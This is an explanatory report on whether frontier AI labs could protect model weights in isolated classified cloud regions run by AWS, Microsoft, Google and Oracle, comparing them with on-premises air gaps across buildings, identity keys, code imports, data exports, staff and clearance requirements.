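# Isolated government cloud regions as an alternative to on-premises air gaps for frontier AI labs

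## What an isolated government cloud region is, and why AI labs are interested

An isolated government cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company runs for classified government work, with no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle all supply isolated clouds to the United States government, and the oldest has held Top Secret data since 2014. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, seem to have a similar problem because they own files that foreign intelligence services would like to copy. Security researchers advise them to plan for keeping those files on a network cut off from the outside world. A lab can build such a network itself, or it might get one from a cloud company that has run them for years.

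### Regions and air gaps

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software that it runs in its own buildings. Customers never touch the machines, but send instructions to the control plane, the provider's software that creates, configures and deletes machines, storage and permissions. Providers group their data centres into regions, and a customer usually picks which region will store its data. Each AWS region has several Availability Zones, each made up of separate data centres with redundant power and networking, so a customer who copies data between zones can keep working if a building fails.

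An air gap means that a network has no connection to any network outside it. An organisation with an air gap on its own premises never installs such a connection. The machines on the site exchange data with each other, and people carry any other data in or out on disks.

Cloud companies use "air-gapped" more loosely. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* explained it as shut off from the rest of the internet, which is accurate for the classified regions but leaves room for other connections. Microsoft's cloud for Secret data connects directly to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret traffic, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Oracle (2023) described its classified regions as connected only to classified US government networks. These regions therefore have remote users, and their security depends partly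 on the networks those users are on. That makes "isolated region" a better name for them than "air gap", which fits a network that its owner runs on its own site with no outside connection.

In an ordinary cloud region, customers log in over the internet and engineers can repair faults from elsewhere. An isolated region is cut off from the internet, so it needs its own copy of everything that would otherwise sit outside. As Microsoft summarises the rule, the Defense Department wants the processing, storage and management parts of a Secret cloud to form one closed environment. Support staff have to be inside as well. Oracle supports its classified regions from dedicated operations centres that only government-cleared staff may enter. For the isolated regions it sells to other governments, Oracle delivers software updates either out of band or through a cross-domain solution, a controlled device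 or service that moves checked data between networks of different classification.

The customer is meant to get a familiar product. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the Pentagon's security rules for cloud companies, says in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) that it expects a Secret cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. Most of the appeal is that users keep the tools they know. However, a flaw in the commercial software probably exists in the isolated copy too, until someone transfers the fix.

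### Commercial, government and classified regions

A "government cloud" may or may not be isolated. Providers sell space to the US government in ordinary commercial regions, in government regions for unclassified data, and in isolated regions for classified data. The Defense Department distinguishes them by Impact Level, a scale from 2 to 6 based on how sensitive the data is.

Ordinary commercial regions fall under Impact Level 2, which covers public information and other data that would do limited harm if it leaked. DISA lets agencies, businesses and the public share one environment at this level and reach it over the internet. AWS's US East and US West regions are approved at this level.

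AWS GovCloud and Azure Government are government cloud regions for unclassified data. GovCloud is approved at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified material and, at Level 5, unclassified national security systems. The customers are mostly public bodies and their contractors. Neither region is air-gapped. Military users typically connect through NIPRNet, the Defense Department's unclassified network, which has its own gateways to the internet, and DISA allows some other Level 4 customers to set up their own internet-based connections. A lab that moved its models into GovCloud would share the cloud with fewer customers and follow stricter rules, but outsiders could still reach the network.

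Isolated regions begin at Impact Level 6 (IL6). Users reach them through private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits, and the infrastructure must be separate from everything else the provider runs. IL6 covers information classified up to Secret. For anything higher, DISA refers readers to the intelligence agencies' cloud services, which have their own approval system.

### The regions that exist

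AWS opened its first government region, GovCloud (US-West), in 2011. It won a $600 million cloud contract with the CIA, and in 2014 it opened Top Secret-East in northern Virginia. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* describes Top Secret-East as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The AWS Secret Region followed in 2017.

AWS had no major competitor for Top Secret cloud work until August 2021, when Microsoft announced that Azure Government Top Secret was generally available. That December, AWS opened a second Top Secret region more than 1,000 miles from the first. The CIA had already chosen AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM in November 2020 for a cloud contract that could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, according to procurement documents reported by Defense One.

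Oracle obtained its Top Secret authorisation in August 2023. Google's came in April 2024, when Leigh Palmer announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that an air-gapped version of its cloud, which agencies can host and manage themselves, had been approved. The Defense Department's approval for Secret data took another year, and Palmer reported it in May 2025 in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*. That approval took nearly three years of work, according to Washington Technology's *Google is ‘all in’ on government business* (2025), so even a company of Google's size cannot produce an accredited isolated cloud quickly.

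AWS had announced a second Secret region for 2025, and says it opened on 22 October of that year (AWS, 2025). The table lists the clouds with their dates and current status, according to the providers and Defense One.

| Cloud | Data it may hold | Start | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret-East and Top Secret-West | Top Secret | 2014 and 2021 | Open, with round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens |
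| AWS Secret Region and Secret-West | Secret | 2017 and 2025 | Open |
| Azure Government Secret | Secret | Before August 2021 | Three regions, over 500 miles apart |
| Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | August 2021 | Several regions; more than 60 services at launch |
| Oracle National Security Regions | Secret and Top Secret | Top Secret from August 2023 | Open, with cleared staff in dedicated operations centres |
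| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Secret and Top Secret | April 2024; IL6 from May 2025 | Google last reviewed its list of IL6 services in April 2026 |
| Oracle Cloud Isolated Region | Other governments' classified data, and private customers' data | Varies by customer | Singapore's armed forces have selected it |

Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* includes servers with GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and Google's own Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash models. Google, which is both a cloud provider and a frontier lab, therefore already offers its models inside an air-gapped cloud. It does this to serve government customers rather than to hide its best model from spies, but it shows that commercial AI models can run there.

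The Oracle Cloud Isolated Region matters because Oracle offers it to the private sector as well as to governments. It starts at three racks, and the customer can choose whether Oracle, a partner or its own staff will operate it. Singapore's armed forces and defence technology agency chose it for their defence work.

### What the accreditations mean

Providers advertise these regions by their accreditations, mainly IL6 and two Intelligence Community Directives, ICD 503 and ICD 705.

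IL6 is the Defense Department's set of requirements for clouds that hold data classified up to Secret. DISA grants provisional authorisation to individual cloud services, not to the company as a whole. A military body that wants to use an authorised service must then accept the remaining risk for its own system.

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 governs how US intelligence agencies approve computer systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) put the current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, into effect in October 2024. Under this version, an official approves a system by explicitly accepting a defined level of risk in running it in a specific environment. Agencies should, where practical, accept each other's assessments of a cloud service without testing it again.

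ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* explains that ICD 705 sets uniform physical and technical requirements for SCIFs, the rooms and facilities where agencies handle their most closely held intelligence. The detailed specifications cover features such as perimeter walls, alarms, soundproofing and protection against electronic emissions from computers. An agency will generally accept a SCIF that another agency has accredited without waivers. Some existing facilities are not up to date, and Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes a January 2025 memorandum that gives all SCIFs in the United States until the end of 2028 to comply.

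For a lab, the wording of ICD 503 matters most. An accreditation records that an official weighed the risks against the needs of a government mission and found them acceptable. That official must be a government employee, so a private company cannot accredit itself under ICD 503, however good its security is. And an official who accepted the risk for intelligence reports has not judged the risk for a file containing a frontier AI model, which may attract different attackers and cause different damage if it leaks.

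### Why model weights are worth stealing

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would choose them over a lab's other secrets. Weights are the product of all the lab's spending on training, data and research. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND counted one case, arguably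 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered.

Weights are also easier to secure than most secrets. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so a thief has to get a lot of data past the defenders, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. An engineer can, however, memorize the model's architecture and leave with it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) addresses this weakness, covering the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. These are spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a lab cannot isolate them all in one place. An isolated region can therefore protect a lab's weights better than its ideas.

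RAND grades the security of weights by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- Security Level 1 (SL1): amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and attacks that aim at nobody in particular.
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or take whatever opportunity they find.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which can each mount more than 100 of them a year.
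- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Labs do not publish where they stand on this scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker personally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

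RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore calls for a lab to store weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers, and to protect them to the government's standard for its most sensitive Top Secret intelligence. RAND also said that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to do so. The Top Secret regions of AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are an obvious place to look because they are cut off from the internet, they hold Top Secret data, and the national security community has already reviewed them.

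### Building the isolation or borrowing it

Whether a lab can work in isolation depends on how it uses its models. RAND assumed that a frontier model normally has to be online to serve paying customers, and saw this as a serious limit on how far a lab could isolate it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab earns more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, and models used mostly in-house need much less internet access. The draft standard, whose listed contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, puts development and training on an air-gapped network.

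The same draft explains why a lab would have to choose early. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind it, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab cannot add secure buildings, suitable hardware and the necessary organisation at short notice. It is now almost the end of 2026, so labs have two or three years left, about as long as Google took to get its air-gapped cloud approved for Secret data.

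A lab that builds its own air-gapped site decides who enters, which software runs and when to install updates. It also has to find land and power, build to a standard such as ICD 705, vet its own staff and learn to operate a network that no supplier can log in to. Cloud providers have already done much of this for the government. They have working designs, cleared staff and experience running a large cloud without the internet. A lab that uses what they have built saves time, but it also relies on the provider's staff, software and working practices as well as its buildings.

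Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on two questions. The first is whether a lab can get this kind of isolation at all. It could try to rent space in an existing government region, but DISA does not regard IL6 clouds as commercially available, because only companies under contract to a federal department may provide them. Or it could have a provider build a private region to the same design, as Oracle offers to do. The design is easier to reproduce than the accreditation, and nobody has yet shown how far either would take a lab towards SL5. Thiergart and colleagues have left a detailed comparison between IL6 and SL5 for a later version of their draft.

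The other question is whether a lab can depend on isolation that somebody else controls. When one company builds its service on another's cloud, DISA treats the service as inheriting the cloud's security posture, whether that means "compliance or noncompliance". Customers inherit weaknesses in the same way. Microsoft's customers did in 2023, when the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key, the secret an identity system uses to mark login tokens as its own. Even if a lab can rent or copy an isolated region, relying on it might be unwise, because cutting a network off from the internet doesn't protect against the provider's own staff and software inside it.

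## Tracing what is separated and what still crosses the boundary

An isolated region duplicates much of a commercial cloud, but the provider still brings in code, hardware and people from outside. A lab can work out what it would be relying on by checking, layer by layer, what the provider has separated from its commercial cloud and what the two still share. Sharing is not always a reason to prefer an on-premises air gap, because a lab would also have to import chips and operating systems for its own site.

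Anyone can read the government's requirements, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) covers Secret (IL6) clouds in some detail. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a particular region meets those requirements. Microsoft directs requests for Azure Government Secret's authorisation letter to DISA. Prowler, a tool that scans AWS accounts for insecure settings, has no built-in way to scan AWS's air-gapped regions.

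AWS is more open about its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for customers who want their data and its operators to stay in the European Union. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, AWS commits to giving those customers reports from outside auditors. The service is unclassified and reachable over the internet, but it shows how AWS duplicates its cloud, and the classified regions probably follow a similar pattern.

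### Buildings, power and fibre

Providers describe their buildings more readily than any other layer. *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds* (Waters, 2021) reported that Microsoft's government clouds use separate data centres and network fibre from commercial Azure. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud. DISA requires Secret clouds to run on dedicated machines in facilities approved for classified work, so government inspectors have presumably checked the walls and locks, but outsiders cannot read their findings.

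DISA can treat part of a commercial data centre as an extension of a military site if the equipment stands in its own room, cage or locked cabinets, with controlled entry, cameras and an intrusion alarm. Classified systems may need more protection. Federal agencies can share servers within a region, because DISA requires physical separation only from customers outside the federal government and accepts software separation between agencies. A lab in a shared region would rely on the provider's virtualisation software, which divides a physical server among customers, to keep the others out. On its own site, the lab would have no other customers to keep out.

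Power supply affects uptime more than the risk of theft. AWS's *Design approach* describes the European cloud, where each Availability Zone has its own generators and cooling and gets its power from independent substations. Providers seem to publish little about power at their classified sites, which presumably draw on the public grid, as a lab's own site would.

Fibre is a greater concern because some of it runs outside the buildings. DISA lets traffic between SIPRNet and a provider's data centre travel over commercial carriers' lines once it leaves government property, as long as strong government-specified encryption protects it. DISA also allows travelling officials to connect over the internet, using the same encryption and approved gateways. Outsiders may therefore be able to record some of this traffic, so the isolation depends on the encryption and gateways as well as on separate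 cables. A lab would face the same problem if it linked two air-gapped sites, but it could avoid outside links by keeping all its work on one site.

### The network and the control plane

Inside the region, DISA distinguishes traffic carrying customers' data from traffic carrying administrators' commands. Administrative traffic is more dangerous because a command can create a machine, copy a disk or change who has access. In a commercial cloud that serves the general public, DISA can only recommend that the provider keep the two apart. In a Secret cloud, management is part of the closed environment. The provider may run the region from another building, but only with dedicated Secret equipment and over SIPRNet or an approved encrypted link. If a provider follows this rule, a hacker who breaks into its ordinary office network will not find a console there that can reach the region.

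The Defense Department can test this itself. DISA reserves the right to run penetration tests, in which authorized hackers look for weaknesses, on any Secret cloud at any time, in coordination with the provider. The results are not public. A lab that paid for a private region would want the same right in its contract.

AWS separates control planes, which sit above the network, by dividing its regions into partitions. AWS's *Partitions* lists its commercial regions, Chinese regions and GovCloud under three separate partitions. Features that automatically copy data between regions work only within a partition. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* describes a partition as a complete version of the AWS software running on its own hardware in its own data centres, and gives the intelligence community's secret cloud as an example.

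The European partition shows how much a provider has to duplicate. AWS gave it separate account and billing systems, whereas its ordinary commercial regions share these to some extent. The partition also has its own domain name service, which translates service names into network addresses, and its own root certificate authority, which issues the certificates that let computers recognise genuine servers.

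The partitions share a design, so anyone with a credit card can study the commercial control plane and learn a good deal about the isolated one. A lab that built its own site could avoid some of this exposure. As the site's only customer, it wouldn't need a cloud control plane and could manage its machines with simpler software. That would leave less code to attack, but the lab's own engineers would have to maintain it.

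### Signing keys and tokens

The control plane carries out a command only if the identity system vouches for the person who sent it. AWS states that every operation in its cloud has to pass through its identity system, which checks the request against its list of users and permissions. Providers differ in the details, but a typical login works like this:

1. A researcher proves who they are to the identity system, for example with a smart card and a PIN.
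2. The identity system writes a token, which gives the researcher's name, the services the token is for and the time it expires.
3. The identity system uses its signing key to calculate a signature from the contents of the token, and attaches it. Changing even one character of the token would make the signature wrong.
4. The researcher's computer sends the token along with each request, such as a request to read a file.
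5. The storage service checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. If the signature is right, the token is still valid and the researcher has permission, the service sends the file.

The storage service never receives the smart card or the PIN. It relies entirely on the signature, so anyone who has the signing key can forge a token in any user's name, and the service will accept it. If the key is stolen, resetting passwords does not help, and the provider has to make every service stop accepting that key.

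This is why separate signing keys can matter more than a separate building. Suppose a provider puts a region in its own guarded building but lets its storage service accept tokens from the commercial identity system. A thief who steals the commercial signing key can forge a token for the lab's most senior administrator. The thief still needs to use a computer that can reach the region, but could do so by infecting a laptop in a connected office or bribing an employee with very limited access. The forged token supplies all the permissions that the laptop or the employee lacks.

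Now suppose the provider puts the lab's machines in a locked room of an ordinary commercial data centre, but gives them an identity system with its own keys. That system would reject tokens made with the stolen commercial key. A burglar who got into the room would mostly find encrypted disks. The building still has to keep out people who could tamper with the machines, but they would have to come in person, whereas a stolen signing key can be used from another continent once there is any route in.

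The separation works only if each service checks for the right key. A programming mistake or a settings file copied from the commercial cloud could make a service accept keys it should reject. In 2023, a failure of this sort allowed access to business email with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

AWS states that each partition has an independent identity system and that credentials from one do not work in another. Microsoft lists identity among the services it provides inside Azure Government Secret, which suggests that the region has its own identity system, but the announcement does not cover which signing keys its services accept. A lab should ask Microsoft to specify those keys in writing.

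Users of Secret clouds, including the provider's own administrators, log in with government hardware cards that rely on a certificate system run by DISA. This means the government rather than the provider decides who can begin a login, although the provider's identity system presumably still issues the tokens that follow. In a private region, a lab would have to set up its own cards and certificates, and it would be unwise to leave this to the provider. On its own site, the lab would probably buy its identity software from an outside supplier, perhaps even the same cloud provider, but it would create the signing key itself and could keep it in the building permanently.

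### Encryption keys

Cloud storage services can encrypt files on disk so that a stolen disk can't be read without the encryption key. DISA requires that Defense Department customers at every Impact Level have the option of sole control over these keys. Customers can keep the keys on the department's own network, rent a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys) that only they manage, or use a provider's key service that the National Security Agency (NSA) has approved. An NSA evaluation takes at least three months, and the evaluators may accept the vendor's written assurance for anything they cannot test directly. Google's air-gapped cloud also supports customer-managed keys and hardware security modules.

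A customer that holds the keys can destroy data without the provider's help. Deleting a key makes every copy of the data encrypted with it unreadable, including backups the customer may not know about. DISA warns against using one key for large amounts of data, because deleting it would also destroy files the customer wanted to keep. A lab would probably want a different key for each model.

DISA says that customer-held keys increase the work the provider's staff would need to do to read the data, but it does not say they make this impossible. Disk encryption stops protecting the weights once a program loads them, because GPUs need them in readable form. The server decrypts them into memory, where software with enough privileges can copy them unless the hardware prevents it. A lab's own air-gapped system has the same weakness, except that the people with those privileges work for the lab.

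### How code gets in

Code is probably the most important thing a provider's commercial and isolated clouds share. AWS says its global teams will keep developing the services in the European cloud, even though only staff in the European Union control access to it. Some work does happen inside the classified regions. Amazon's recruitment page *Security on a global scale* describes a team that develops and deploys tools on air-gapped networks for the US intelligence community. But rewriting a whole cloud there would make little sense, because the selling point is that customers get the same product as in the commercial cloud.

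A new release therefore starts in the commercial cloud, where the provider's developers write and test it. The provider signs it so that others can detect changes, and staff on the unclassified side then review it. *How Second Front Game Warden enables classified workloads on AWS* (Sims, Minichino and Diepenbrock) describes a commercial platform for outside companies that want to sell software in AWS's classified regions. The platform scans each program for known vulnerabilities and insecure settings. If it finds more risk than the agency has agreed to accept, it can block the program or restore the previous version. Providers don't publish the equivalent steps for their own code.

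The release then has to cross the boundary, and there are a few ways to carry it.

The simplest way to bring software across the boundary is on physical media. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download the software on a connected computer, copy it to a portable drive and carry it in. Staff inside then compare the file's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, with the one Google supplied. A match shows that nobody changed the file on the way, but the check can't detect code that someone added before Google calculated the checksum. Google allows either SHA256 or MD5 checksums, and a lab should use SHA256, because attackers have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

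A data diode does the same job without anyone carrying a drive. AWS (2024) describes a common design that uses a single strand of optical fibre, with a transmitter at the sending end and only a receiver at the other. No software fault can make data flow backwards, because the receiving end has no transmitter. The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation over that link that a file arrived intact.

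Where data has to move both ways, organisations use a data guard, typically a single server with a hardened operating system and a separate network card for each network. It inspects everything that passes and blocks anything it does not recognise or that breaks its rules. Diodes and guards are both cross-domain solutions, which AWS warns are expensive, usually need a lot of customisation and are awkward to change once an official has approved them. An attacker who finds a flaw in a guard's software may also be able to get data past the guard. For protecting weights, a diode that only lets data in is much safer.

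AWS runs a cross-domain service called AWS Diode, which can carry compiled code as well as documents into classified regions. As of December 2020, companies could use it only to supply data or services to the US government, according to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020). AWS now marks that paper as historical reference, so the terms may have changed. Mohseni (2025) reported in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that an AWS cross-domain solution now moves data between DISA's unclassified and Secret software development environments, a job that had often involved burning CDs by hand.

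AWS does not let customers install their own hardware in its data centres, so a lab that rented space there could not put its own diode at the edge of the region. It would have to rely on AWS's diode or place a device at its own offices, where the device would control only the lab's link and not the provider's.

After the transfer, staff inside check the release again and install it. Sonatype, which supplies lists of known software vulnerabilities, uses a small-scale version of the whole process. A computer on the unclassified side verifies the signature on each bundle of data, a cross-domain solution carries the bundle across, and a local service on the classified side loads it. On Google's air-gapped appliance, a smaller portable product, the person who runs an upgrade needs a permission that only the customer's own administrator can grant, according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch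 device*. The customer can therefore block the provider's code, but needs someone who can judge when to do so.

#### Why services arrive late

Adapting software for an isolated region and getting it authorised take time. Commercial software often assumes that it can reach public internet addresses and standard certificate authorities, neither of which exists in an isolated region. Rancher Government, a software vendor, says in its Intelligence Community News article *Speed. Security. Simplicity. Rancher Government Transforms Kubernetes Operations in Classified Environments* that customers previously had to rewrite code before they could fully use its cluster-management software in classified AWS regions. New services need their own authorisation, and DISA also wants 30 days' notice of significant changes. It can withdraw its authorisation if a provider makes a risky change without approval.

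As a result, providers add services in stages. Azure Government Secret had just over 35 services around the time it received its Secret-level authorisation, and 73 by August 2021, according to Waters. AWS brought DataSync, its tool for copying large numbers of files, to its Secret Region in May 2025, more than seven years after that region opened (AWS, 2025). A lab that wanted the newest GPUs and the software to run them might also have to wait, unless its contract gave them priority.

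Delaying updates gives other customers a chance to find a fault before it reaches the region. But it also delays security fixes, and attackers can study a fix published for the commercial cloud to find the flaw that the isolated copy still has. Updates can also introduce new faults. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* list security patches alongside problems, including errors in creating some GPU machines and a disabled storage audit log. For a lab, that log might be the only record of who had read the weights.

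Planted code is harder to catch because scanners look mainly for known vulnerabilities and bad settings, which a competent spy inside the provider would avoid. If the provider signs the altered release, it passes every signature and checksum test on the way in. Once installed, the planted code cannot send the weights directly to its author, because the region has no internet connection. It could still disable a login check for an accomplice, damage the model, or hide data in something the region is allowed to export.

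A lab-run air gap has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its operating systems, GPU drivers and machine-learning libraries, and the fixes for them, all come from outside. The lab would import much less code than a whole cloud needs and could decide for itself how long to wait before using it. But it would have to pay for all the reviewing, whereas a cloud provider can spread that cost over many government customers. A lab could also ask a provider whether staff inside the region could manage without new deliveries. According to ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises*, AWS says its staff there could, because they have their own copy of the source code needed to keep the service running if they lose contact with the rest of the company.

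### What comes out

Anything that leaves the region could carry secrets. Providers want usage records for billing and capacity planning, and fault reports to help them fix their software. In the European cloud, AWS keeps customers' files and the labels and permissions customers create inside the boundary, but it lets internal system measurements out so that its global teams can help with performance, capacity and security. It has not published a similar account for its classified regions.

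A provider with a Defense Department authorisation must also send the government monthly vulnerability scans and annual assessments. These contain no customer files, but a list of unpatched weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker.

Under DISA's rules, customers own their data and the logs they create, but unless the contract states otherwise, the provider owns the logs it makes about how customers use the service. Those logs could show when a training run started, how many GPUs it used and how large the resulting files were. That information would interest a competitor or a foreign government even without the model weights.

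Google Cloud's *Supportability* describes how fault reports leave Google's air-gapped cloud. An operator selects the faulty parts of the system, and a tool collects their settings, logs and measurements into one file. The tool removes sensitive words using a standard list of items such as usernames, network addresses and customer names, which the customer can extend. It lists what it has removed and flags anything suspicious that remains. The first two levels of support may come from a local partner. If they cannot solve the problem, sharing the file with Google requires permission, and the customer can set rules on who sees it and for how long. Sending reports to the hardware supplier also requires permission, as well as checks on the support engineer's nationality and location.

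A word filter suits this kind of text, but it would not detect a fragment of a model, which looks like random numbers. Crash data is the main concern because when a program fails, the operating system may save a copy of its memory for engineers to study. On a server that was running a model, that copy could contain weights or encryption keys. Google lists inspection of the file as optional. A lab should require it and keep memory copies inside the region.

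For Defense Department systems, an authorising official must approve any transfer from a more sensitive cloud to a less sensitive one, and someone must monitor the connection. A private region would need an equivalent official, preferably employed by the lab. A lab with its own air gap would decide for itself what to send to suppliers. If it sent nothing, it would often have to solve its hardware and software problems alone.

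### Hardware and staff

Providers buy much of their hardware from other companies. Google designs each installation of its air-gapped cloud after surveying the customer's site, and an outside manufacturer ships the finished racks. Operators also have to update the servers' firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. DISA requires a plan from the provider for keeping counterfeit parts and malicious code out of a Secret cloud, and assesses it before authorising the service. These plans are not generally public.

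A lab that built its own site would still face supply-chain risk, because it would buy from many of the same manufacturers as a cloud company. It might manage that risk somewhat less well, since a large cloud company has more staff to inspect deliveries and more influence over suppliers. On its own site, the lab could keep visiting repair engineers away from its machines and destroy broken parts before they left the building, but it would have to negotiate to do this in someone else's data centre.

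Only US citizens with at least a Secret clearance may have access to a Secret cloud's systems. Those whose mistakes could affect the whole government also need a more thorough background investigation. When a provider grants administrators temporary access for a particular task, the supervisor needs the higher level of investigation and the person doing the work needs the lower one. Even cleaners must have clearance-level vetting or an escort.

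These rules cover people who have access to the systems, but not the much larger number who write the code for the commercial cloud. This is the biggest gap in this layer. AWS also plans for its European staff to consult its specialists elsewhere when they need to solve a problem quickly. The same people may also run several regions. In a job advertisement, AWS describes a team that standardises and automates work across its restricted regions. That should reduce mistakes, but it also suggests that one bad script or corrupt engineer could affect more than one region.

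A lab that ran its own site could choose every person with access, but would have to vet them without the government's powers to investigate people and grant clearances.

### Four questions for every layer

A lab can compare the layers more easily by asking, for each layer, who holds the keys, who can push code, who can log in, and what leaves. "Keys" includes signing keys, encryption keys and physical door keys. "Pushing code" means changing the software or firmware that the layer runs on, which often gives a person as much power as a login.

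Imagine a lab whose provider has built it a private isolated region. The lab keeps its weights in the region's storage service, which encrypts each file with a key from a hardware security module that only the lab manages. GPU servers fetch the weights to run a model. The provider's staff operate the region, and an encrypted link connects it to the lab's secure offices. The lab might fill in the answers as follows, with staff in the columns rather than in their own row.

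| Layer | Who holds the keys? | Who can push code? | Who can log in? | What leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and fibre | The provider's guards | Suppliers of door and cooling controls | Cleared technicians and escorted visitors | Failed disks |
| Network | The lab, for the link to its offices | The provider's network engineers | The provider's network engineers | Whatever lab staff send to their offices |
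| Control plane | The provider | The provider's commercial developers, after review | Lab administrators and provider operators | Usage records |
| Identity system | The provider, for the signing key; the lab, for login cards | The provider's commercial developers, after review | A few provider operators | Login records |
| Encryption keys | The lab | The maker of the hardware module | Two lab officers acting together | Nothing |
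| Software and updates | The provider, for signing releases | The provider's import team | The provider's import team | Nothing, if updates come in through a diode |
| Monitoring data | The lab, for approving exports | The provider's commercial developers, after review | The provider's support staff | Fault reports and crash data |
| Hardware supply | Chip makers, for signing firmware | Chip makers | Visiting repair engineers | Faulty parts |

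The lab alone controls the encryption keys for the weights, but the storage service decrypts a file for anyone who presents a valid token, and the provider holds the key that signs the tokens. A dishonest operator who could use that signing key could write a token in a researcher's name and receive the decrypted weights. The lab's encryption key would never leave the module that holds it, and the logs would show an ordinary user request. To prevent this, the lab could set the module to release keys for weights only after a second check that the provider cannot forge, such as a signature from one of the lab's own login cards.

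The remaining group, people who can push code, could alter a storage service to keep a copy of every file it decrypts, and no login check would stop this. The thief would then have to get the copy out, so the last column is important. If the lab limits fault reports to 100 megabytes a day, sending out one terabyte through them would take about 27 years. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link to the lab's offices, it would take a little over two hours. The lab should therefore worry more about its own link than about fault reports, and either restrict the link to small files or do without it. It should also leave out tools like DataSync, which are built to move large amounts of data quickly.

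If the lab filled in the same table for its own air gap, its employees would replace the provider's in most cells. The chip makers would stay in the same cells, and outside software suppliers would replace the provider's developers.

A provider may decline to fill in some cells because it keeps many details of its classified regions confidential. The lab should then enter the worst plausible answer and check whether another layer would still stop the theft. For example, if the provider will not disclose who can use the signing key, the lab has to assume that any of the provider's operators can, and it should use the region only if the second check on the encryption keys is in place.

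## Finding a way in: who may use these regions and on what terms

Before a lab can negotiate over signing keys and login rights, it has to qualify as a customer. To use the government's classified regions, it must do classified work for the government. A lab can also pay a provider to build a similar site in a private data centre without any agency's permission, but the site may not be accredited, and some of these products stay connected to the provider's network. In both cases the lab should check which copies of its weights the arrangement would protect, because companies have so far used these arrangements mainly to supply customers with models that also run elsewhere.

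### Finding a sponsor

A US company needs a facility clearance, which covers the company as a whole, before it or its employees can see classified information. The federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, published in the eCFR, requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself. The agency in charge of clearances must also find that the company needs access to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign government. A lab that only wants a safer place for its own files would struggle to show such a need.

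The company must be organised under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that clearing it would harm the national interest, so a lab with large foreign investors should expect questions about them. Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official all need personal clearances. The company needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

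A lab could put its classified work in a subsidiary, because the government assesses parent companies and subsidiaries separately, but it may require the parent to hold a clearance too, at the subsidiary's level or higher. An agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

A lab cannot reliably predict how long a facility clearance will take, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles applications for the Pentagon, does not publish a processing time. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. A lab that hopes to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would need to find a sponsor soon.

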